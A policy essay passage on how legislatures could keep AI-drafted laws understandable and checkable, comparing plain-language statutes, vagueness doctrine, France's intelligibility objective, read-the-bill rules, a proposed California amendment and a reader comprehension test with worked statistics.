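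People can also compare two separate reviews to estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose one model finds six real defects, another finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second model found half of the first one's six, so it probably found about half of all the defects, which puts the total at about ten. The lists contain eight different defects, so about two remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both models tend to find the same easy defects.

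Adversarial reviewers also have a motive to look: the opposition party has good reason to find the company's waiver, and a rival firm has even more. An office can test any reviewer, human or AI, by planting known errors in a copy of the bill and counting how many the reviewer finds. The office would learn in an hour what Jones and colleagues' participants could learn only from feedback.

Spot checks work much better on an explanation than on the bill itself. If a summary misstates one provision in ten, checking 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰). The aide should check some sentences from the summary against the bill to catch invented claims, and look for some of the bill's provisions in the summary to catch omissions. The aide must choose both samples at random, after the summary is final. These checks can show that a summary is generally unreliable, but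 they will probably miss a single false sentence about a waiver.

### Why a bill is harder to check than a proof

Mathematicians can avoid most of these difficulties by using a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter which model wrote it or whether anyone can follow the model's explanation.

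Even random checks are more powerful in mathematics than in law. Zhang and colleagues mention Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for checking the product of two large tables of numbers. The checker multiplies the tables by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. One wrong entry among a million shows up at least half the time, so ten tests leave less than one chance in 1,000 of missing it. The test works because the arithmetic carries an error in one entry into the final result, whereas an error in a bill stays in its own provision until somebody reads that provision or is affected by it.

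With a proof assistant, people only have to check that the formal statement of a theorem matches what they meant. This is usually manageable, because a theorem that takes 300 pages to prove may take only three lines to state. A bill has no proof, and every provision is part of the statement, so the equivalent check covers the whole bill.

Checking the meaning of a law would also require agreement on how to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees cover only statements that are definitely true or false. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the method of interpretation as a choice that designers of law-abiding AI systems have to make. A textualist, who goes by the law's words, might hold that the hospital provision removes only interest, while a purposivist, who goes by the law's purpose, might read "section 21" as a slip for "section 12".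 A program could apply either method, but it couldn't prove that a court would choose the same one. No method of interpretation can establish that sparing hospital patients is good policy.

Software can check narrower things, such as whether a cited section exists or whether two coded exceptions conflict. Legislators could extend this by writing a few short statements that must hold in every case, such as "nobody in hospital on the filing date pays a penalty". If the penalty depends on ten yes-or-no facts, a program can test the statement against all 1,024 combinations and report any that break it. The legislator would need to understand one sentence instead of working through 1,024 combinations or trusting an explanation of them. But the result would still depend on how someone had coded the bill, including whether they counted six hours in an emergency department as being in hospital.

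## Rules that would require law to stay understandable

Legislators could refuse to pass a bill that people don't understand, even though they can't prove that a bill is sound. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose two related measures, tracking the complexity of legislation and requiring AI outputs to be highly understandable. If the second were binding, it would be a legibility requirement, a rule that a law, or a decision made under it, must meet a stated standard of human understandability.

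Each proposal is one item in a list, with little detail. Kulveit and colleagues don't say who would judge whether a law is understandable, how high the standard would be, or what would happen to a law that fell short. Researchers have tested debate and critique as ways to supervise AI systems, but nobody appears to have tested a legibility requirement for AI-drafted law. The best evidence comes from older rules for human drafters.

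Kulveit and colleagues also expect limits on AI influence, such as mandatory human oversight and restrictions on what AI systems may own, to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits often sacrifice something of value, and the more they sacrifice, the more people gain by getting around them. This concern applies less to rules that keep law legible, because clear law is useful to its readers. A carpenter who can find her filing deadline in a minute has no reason to evade the rule that made it clear. However, a company whose exemption would not survive a careful reading has a reason to evade such a rule, as does a government in a hurry.

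The paper adds that limits work poorly if only some countries adopt them. This is mainly a problem for bans on AI drafting, because a country with a ban would lose whatever speed and accuracy AI offers while its rivals kept both. A legibility requirement lets drafters use any tool as long as people can understand the result, and it helps a country's residents even if no other country has one. The requirement would still slow lawmaking, which could matter in a banking crisis. A legislature could let an urgent law take effect at once but lapse after six months unless it met the standard by then. Governments would be tempted to call too many laws urgent, so the exemption should require a supermajority.

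### Plain-language laws

The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents that people need in order to get a benefit, file taxes or comply with federal requirements. It defines plain writing as clear, concise and well-organized writing that suits its audience. The Act doesn't cover regulations or statutes, and nobody can sue to enforce it. An agency could therefore send a carpenter a clear leaflet about a regulation that neither she nor her accountant can follow. Agencies must report on their compliance every year, but they don't have to test their documents on readers, so the reports can't show whether people understand more than they did in 2010.

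A business can comply with Connecticut's law on consumer contracts by keeping its sentences under 22 words on average and no longer than 50 words each, and by meeting similar limits on paragraphs and syllables. Anyone can check a contract against these limits in seconds. But a language model can rewrite almost any contract to meet them, and the new version may still be hard to understand because it refers the reader to many other clauses.

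### Courts that strike down unclear law

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, US courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and judges free to apply it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court had already tried in four cases to explain which crimes counted.

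This sanction has force, but it deals only with vagueness. A schedule of 1,024 late-filing penalties would probably survive, because each entry is precise. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because they expect businesses to look up the rules before acting. A judge usually considers whether a law is too vague only after the government has tried to punish someone.

France comes closer to a legibility requirement. In December 1999 its constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, recognised the "accessibility and intelligibility of the law" as a constitutional objective. According to *L'exigence d'accessibilité et d'intelligibilité de la loi* (Benezech, 2020), this objective requires parliament to adopt sufficiently precise provisions and unambiguous wording.

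The court has occasionally objected to complexity itself. In December 2005 it struck down an article of the 2006 budget that capped certain tax breaks. It reasoned that taxpayers needed to be able to work out in advance how the cap would affect them. It criticised the article's length, its interlocking provisions and its many references to other provisions that were just as tangled. It found the article incomprehensible to taxpayers and sometimes ambiguous even to professionals. Researchers count much the same features when they measure legal complexity. The court didn't set a limit for any of them, and it accepted that a good enough public reason can justify a complex law.

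Most of the other French cases involve plain mistakes. Benezech describes a 2003 provision that parliament put in the wrong part of the electoral code, and a 2008 provision that introduced a contradiction into a law on public contracts. In 2014 the court rejected a demand for a report on ending motorway concessions because, according to the Conseil constitutionnel commentary, the report's subject didn't fit its deadline of 31 December 2014, two days after the ruling. In 2013 the highest administrative court annulled parts of a decree that cited an article that didn't exist. A rule like this would catch an AI drafter's invented citation, but would be less likely to catch a hospital exemption that cites the wrong section of a real statute.

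Only about ten decisions had struck down provisions on this ground by 2020, and people who challenge a law already in force can't rely on the objective by itself. Benezech concludes that the objective may have done more for the court's authority than for the quality of the law. An article from the Conseil constitutionnel maintains that it has had concrete effects on legislative work. The small number of decisions is consistent with either view, since drafters who fear the court may fix a bill before it reaches the court. Settling the question would require comparing drafts from before and after 1999.

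In 2023, Italy's constitutional court went further and struck down a budget provision from the region of Molise as "radically obscure", because readers couldn't identify with reasonable certainty even a core of cases to which it applied. Ferracuti explains that the court relied on the constitution's guarantee of equality. That makes sense, because officials who can't tell what a rule means will apply it differently to similar people. But a law can be very hard to follow without being that obscure, and courts usually won't strike it down.

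### Limits on what goes into a bill

More than 40 US state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, mainly so that legislators can't hide an unpopular provision in a popular bill or bundle several proposals that would fail separately. The rule helps legislators notice provisions they might otherwise miss, such as a tax exemption in a bill on school meals. It does little to make a bill with 1,000 provisions easier to understand if they are all about tax.

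The rule also has no fixed threshold for what counts as one subject. A judge can treat "taxation" as one subject, or treat late-filing penalties and the taxation of investment funds as two. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen studied how appeal judges in five states applied the rule to laws proposed by voters. In the states that enforced it aggressively, judges upheld 83% of the measures whose policy they were likely to favour, based on their party affiliation, and 42% of those they were likely to oppose. Judges could show the same bias if a legibility requirement had them decide whether a law was "understandable".

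### Rules that would make legislators read

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a climate bill of about 1,500 pages that no member could have read in full, because no complete copy existed. Volokh's *A read-the-bill rule for Congress* describes how party leaders replaced a 1,000-page text with a 1,200-page one on Monday evening, then added 300 pages of amendments at 3 a.m. on Friday, just before the debate. The House clerk's office had to set the new text and the amendments side by side. The bill passed by 219 votes to 212.

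Volokh proposes that legislators vote no or abstain on any bill they haven't had time to read. No statute would enforce this norm, which would accompany a second norm of writing bills in readable language. A bill in the U.S. Congress cites an older practice from Thomas Jefferson's 1801 manual of Senate procedure, under which the clerk read every bill aloud in full twice. The third reading covered only the title, because by then every senator had a printed copy.

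Modern bills make this much harder. In *Irrational expectations*, Levinson (2010) thinks it irrational to expect members to read them all, and contrasts the 848-page financial reform bill of 2010 with the original bills for Social Security (29 pages) and the Federal Trade Commission (eight). Most of the legislators Jones interviewed said they didn't have time, and Jones warns that a read-the-bill norm could make legislation worse.

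Reading a bill may not help much either. The Cato Institute points out that a typical bill is a confusing series of edits to existing law, such as an instruction to replace a full stop with a semicolon. A legislator could read every word and learn almost nothing without the current statute to compare it with. This is a good reason to adopt Volokh's second norm as well as the first, and to give legislators a copy of the statute with the changes marked.

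After the 2010 elections, the House adopted a milder rule, under which a bill must be available for three days before a vote. At two minutes a page, the climate bill would take 50 hours to read, or nearly 17 hours a day over those three days. The House can also set its own rules aside, and *Interpreting by the Rules* argues that Congress breaks its rules with impunity. The paper is about how courts should read statutes, but its argument also gives reason to doubt that a procedural rule will restrain a majority that wants to move quickly.

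Jones reproduces a model bill from an activist website that would require legislators to swear, before voting on any bill, that they have read it, know it and understand it. The only way to test the oath would be to examine the legislator on the bill. A legislator might sincerely believe that a tax bill protects people in hospital and be wrong because of one misplaced section number.

AI also changes what such rules can achieve. Party leaders in 2009 ran out of time to assemble a full text. With an AI drafter, they could have produced a complete copy minutes before the vote, but members would not have understood it any better. A waiting period still helps because it gives opponents, journalists and other AI systems time to look for problems. Its length should depend on how much of the text is new.

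### Duties to give reasons

A duty to give reasons applies mainly to decisions and regulations. It can be effective when a court is willing to examine the reasons. In 1983 the US Supreme Court set aside a federal agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags alone. The agency issued a new requirement the following year.

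That case depended on the agency finding it hard to produce a good explanation for a bad decision, and a language model removes much of that difficulty. A resolution before the California Legislature in 2023–24 supported the principle that an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The audit requirement is useful, but "satisfactory" is a weak test if the system is good at producing explanations that people accept.

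A stricter rule could require reasons that someone can check. The carpenter's penalty notice might have to state which fact decided the matter and what change would have reversed the decision: "You were in hospital for six days. With seven days, you would have paid nothing." Her adviser could check this in the tax office's software, and she could appeal against the unpublished seven-day rule.

Even basic rights of this kind have been hard to enact. In 2025 a California bill that would have required disclosure and appeals for a wide range of AI decisions stalled for the third legislative session in a row, according to CalMatters.

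### Disclosure and guidelines for parliaments

Some legislators already volunteer that they have used AI. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) names Clyde Vanel in New York, Ro Khanna in the US House, and Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes.

Requiring sponsors to disclose AI use would help reviewers decide what to examine more closely. But a sponsor who expects to lose votes by disclosing it has a reason to keep quiet, as Rosário did in Porto Alegre, and nobody can reliably prove that a chatbot wrote a paragraph. If AI helps with nearly every bill, labeling them all won't help reviewers decide where to look. A list of the provisions the model added would be more useful, because a committee can ask about a particular clause.

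Parliaments have few binding rules on their own use of AI. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports survey results from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of national parliaments. In 2024, 29% of the parliaments surveyed used AI, up from 10% in 2020, but only 7% had comprehensive laws and internal rules to manage it. The paper also warns of "shadow AI", which legislators and staff use without telling the institution.

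Voluntary guidelines fill part of the gap. In July 2024 the Westminster Foundation for Democracy published 40 guidelines by 22 experts, covering ethics, human autonomy, privacy, oversight, system design and training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union has published its own. Both sets deal mainly with how parliaments choose and supervise their AI tools. That is worth doing, but a parliament could have secure, well-documented tools and well-trained staff and still pass a tax act that accountants can't follow.

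### Keeping lawmaking in human hands

John Nay, who studies AI and law, would set a stricter rule and reserve lawmaking for people, including the writing of regulations and judicial opinions. *Law Informs Code* (2022) argues that AI systems should learn from the law what people value, which works only if the law expresses human values. If AI systems wrote the law, other AI systems would be learning their values from AI-written text.

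That is a good argument about where law should come from, but human authorship doesn't guarantee that people can understand the law. People wrote the tax break cap that the French court rejected. In an article that Bar-Siman-Tov discusses, Michał Araszkiewicz and Monika Florczak-Wątor take almost the opposite position to Nay's, calling AI assistance in drafting a constitutional imperative because it can find ambiguities and contradictions that human drafters miss. The two positions are compatible if people decide what the law should do and AI systems check the wording for faults.

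Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants to put a similar division into the state constitution. Her amendment, which she planned to introduce on 7 December 2026, would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law made in breach of that rule. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. The amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both houses and then voters' approval.

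Krell didn't explain to NPR how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human judgement. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, objects that such a rule needs precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom". Rosário, for example, read the free-water clause that ChatGPT wrote for Porto Alegre's water-meter ordinance, liked it and kept it. Judges could disagree about whether that was a human decision or approval of one that a machine had already made. The same question arises when a legislator adopts a lobbyist's draft, which NPR notes is common.

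The sanction makes this vagueness worse. If the carpenter relied on a tax exemption for three years and a court then found that the sponsor's aide had accepted a chatbot's draft without much thought, the exemption would disappear even if it was clear, popular and properly applied. This risk could make it harder for people to rely on the law, even though the rule is meant to keep them in charge of it. Opponents of any law would also have a reason to demand its sponsor's chat records, which would discourage sponsors from keeping them.

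The amendment would be safer if it required specific human acts, such as a public hearing at which the sponsor answers questions about each main provision. A court can check whether a hearing took place without judging how carefully anyone thought. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania told NPR that legislators who rely on AI too much might stop thinking problems through, but also that AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. Compulsory hearings would address his concern without giving up those possible benefits.

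A legislature could also require its approval for major government uses of AI before they begin. Oakland and San Francisco already require city departments to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. For software that decides tax or benefit cases, approval would mean little unless the legislature saw the rule the software applies. The Robodebt proposal that went to Australia's Cabinet, for example, left out income averaging. An agency seeking approval should have to submit some worked cases, including one about a person who earned money for only half the year, and commit to the results.

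### Making authors explain their work

Computer scientists have begun to deal with a similar problem in their field. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and the conference makes these public under the authors' names.

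The committee asks whether a person can explain the proof and doesn't try to establish who or what wrote it, which avoids the problem in Krell's amendment. However, the rule hasn't kept the number of submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

A legislature could ask a bill's sponsor for a ten-minute public recording explaining what the bill changes and working through three cases. A carpenter who received an unexpected penalty could compare it with the sponsor's explanation, though the tax office would still apply the statute, however good the explanation. A sponsor can read out a chatbot's script, but live questions from an opponent would be harder to script. Legislatures also tend to turn such duties into paperwork. Since 2011 the US House has required sponsors to state which constitutional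 power supports each bill. Feingold (2014), a former US senator, considers the rule a step forward but calls it unnecessarily bureaucratic and too narrow.

### Testing a draft on readers

A legislature could test its drafts much as Colliard and Georg tested bank rules, by asking readers to apply them and counting the mistakes.

Suppose an independent office asks 200 self-employed people to read a draft rule on late tax returns. It gives them the case of a carpenter who spent six days in hospital and filed a week late, and asks what penalty she owes. The draft passes if at least 80% of them answer correctly.

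A different group of 200 would give a slightly different score. If 80% of all self-employed people would answer correctly, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The table shows what this does to the pass mark.

| Share of all self-employed people who would answer correctly | Chance that the draft passes |
|---|---|
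| 75% | 6% |
| 80% | About half |
| 85% | 98% |

The test is good at telling a clear draft from a poor one, but a single result of 79% or 81% is too close to 80% to show which side of that line a draft falls on. If the legislature wants to be confident that at least 80% of people would understand the rule, it should require 170 correct answers, or 85%. Halving the margin of error would take 800 readers.

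Retesting would weaken the test quickly. A draft that only 75% of people understand has a 6% chance of passing once, but if its sponsor can try ten times with new readers, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 0.46

A language model could supply ten trivially different versions in a minute, so the office should limit the number of attempts or combine the results of all of them.

The choice of questions matters as much as the number of readers. If the carpenter's case had only two possible answers, the expected score would be 80% even if only 60% of readers understood the rule and the rest guessed. Asking for an amount in dollars makes guessing much harder. The office should also score each case separately. If 95% of readers get each of four easy cases right but only 25% get the hospital case right, the average is 81% and the draft passes, even though three-quarters of readers have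 misunderstood the exception that matters most to people who are ill.

The sponsor should also decide the right answers and write them down before seeing the draft, because a drafter could otherwise raise the score by deleting the hospital exception. A draft would then have to produce the results the sponsor wanted and make them clear to readers. If three experienced tax lawyers can't agree on how the draft applies to a case, the office can tell that it is unclear without testing it on 200 readers.

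### Precision, discretion and delay

A comprehension test need not sacrifice precision, as drafters will object it does, because the office can choose readers to suit the rule. Precision would suffer if, say, a rule on the taxation of investment funds were tested only on members of the public. Self-employed people should be able to follow a filing deadline, but fund accountants are the right readers for a rule that only they apply. Choosing readers this way matches the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's relaxed standard of legibility to professionals. Drafters can still use technical terms that the chosen readers understand.

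The risk to flexible standards is more serious. Readers will disagree about whether six days in hospital is a "reasonable excuse", so a drafter who needs 160 matching answers has a reason to replace those words with a seven-day rule. The correct answer for some cases should therefore be that an officer has to decide. The sponsor would then have to state openly that the law leaves the question to officials, and the test would check whether readers realise this. If there were too many such answers, legislators would see how much they were delegating.

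The delay and the expense seem manageable. If 200 readers spend half an hour each and receive $30 an hour, the office pays them $3,000, and it also pays staff to write the cases. A test could take a week or two. That would be too much for a bill to rename a post office but small for a tax rule that will bind thousands of people for ten years. The office could use measures of legal complexity to choose which bills to test, and add a few at random so that a drafter who games the measures can't be sure of avoiding a test. This would put Kulveit and colleagues' first proposal to use without letting a word count decide whether a bill passes the test.

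A failed draft should go back to its drafters, but the legislature could overrule the office by a public vote. Striking the law down later would hurt people who had relied on it. A gentler sanction would protect readers directly. If most readers thought that six days in hospital excused a late return, the tax office couldn't penalise someone else who had read the law the same way. US courts already do something similar when they interpret a genuinely ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

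The office would also need to run the test cases through the software that will decide such cases, because the software may apply a different rule from the one in the text. If 180 readers say the carpenter filed on time at 11 p.m. but the software fines her because the queue closed at noon, the software is misapplying a clear text. The office could repeat this check every year, since an agency can change its software without asking the legislature.

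### How the designs compare

| Rule | What it tests | Who judges | Threshold | Sanction | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Writing Act | Wording of agency documents | The agency | Clear, concise, well organized | None in court | Leave the difficulty in the regulation |
| Connecticut contract law | Length of words, sentences and paragraphs | Anyone, then a court | Fixed numbers | Small damages | Chop up the sentences |
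| Void for vagueness | Whether people can tell what a law forbids | Judges | A judgement | The law is unenforceable | Add endless precise detail |
| French intelligibility objective | Clarity and excessive complexity | Constitutional court | A judgement | The provision is void | Claim a public reason for the complexity |
| Single-subject rules | Breadth of a bill | Judges | One "subject" | All or part of the law is void | Choose a broad title |
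| Volokh's read-the-bill norm | Whether members have read the text | Each member | The whole bill | Disapproval | Skim it |
| Krell amendment | Whether AI replaced human decisions | Not stated | Not stated | The law is invalid | Keep quiet about the AI |
| Comprehension test | Readers' answers to cases | Independent office | 85% right on each case | Back to the drafters | Get easy cases chosen |

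Of these designs, only the comprehension test measures whether readers understand a law, but it doesn't replace the others. A test on 200 taxpayers won't reveal an exemption that affects one company unless somebody writes a test case about that company. A waiting period gives the company's rivals time to find the exemption. The test is also untried on legislation, so a legislature should start with a few tax or benefit rules and see whether drafts that score well lead to fewer mistakes and appeals.

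### Whether readers need to understand law without AI

The most basic objection is that these rules will be unnecessary. If the carpenter's AI assistant can tell her what any law requires, she gains little from being able to read it herself, and keeping law readable would sacrifice useful detail to preserve a skill people no longer use. She already relies on an accountant. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1979 that people must be able to foresee the consequences of the law "if need be with appropriate advice", and advice from a good AI assistant might well qualify.

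The objection is right about many everyday uses. A person who wants to know one deadline needs a correct answer and may not care where it comes from. But somebody has to be able to tell when the assistant is wrong. If no accountant, judge or legislator can work out the rule unaided, they can only compare one AI system's answer with another's. Calo warns that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Without that skill, they would also find it hard to recognise a bad draft.

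People also need to understand law so they can question it. The carpenter may want to argue that the hospital exception is too narrow, and a committee may want to know why one company pays no penalty. An assistant can help them make the argument, but they have to know roughly what the rule is before they can object to it.

A legislature could allow for this by running the test twice, once with members of the public using a free, state-checked assistant and once with professionals working without AI. A rule that the public can use only with an assistant might be acceptable, as long as the government provides the assistant and takes responsibility for its errors. If professionals can't apply a rule without AI, it should go back to its drafters, because nobody could independently check what the assistant tells the public.
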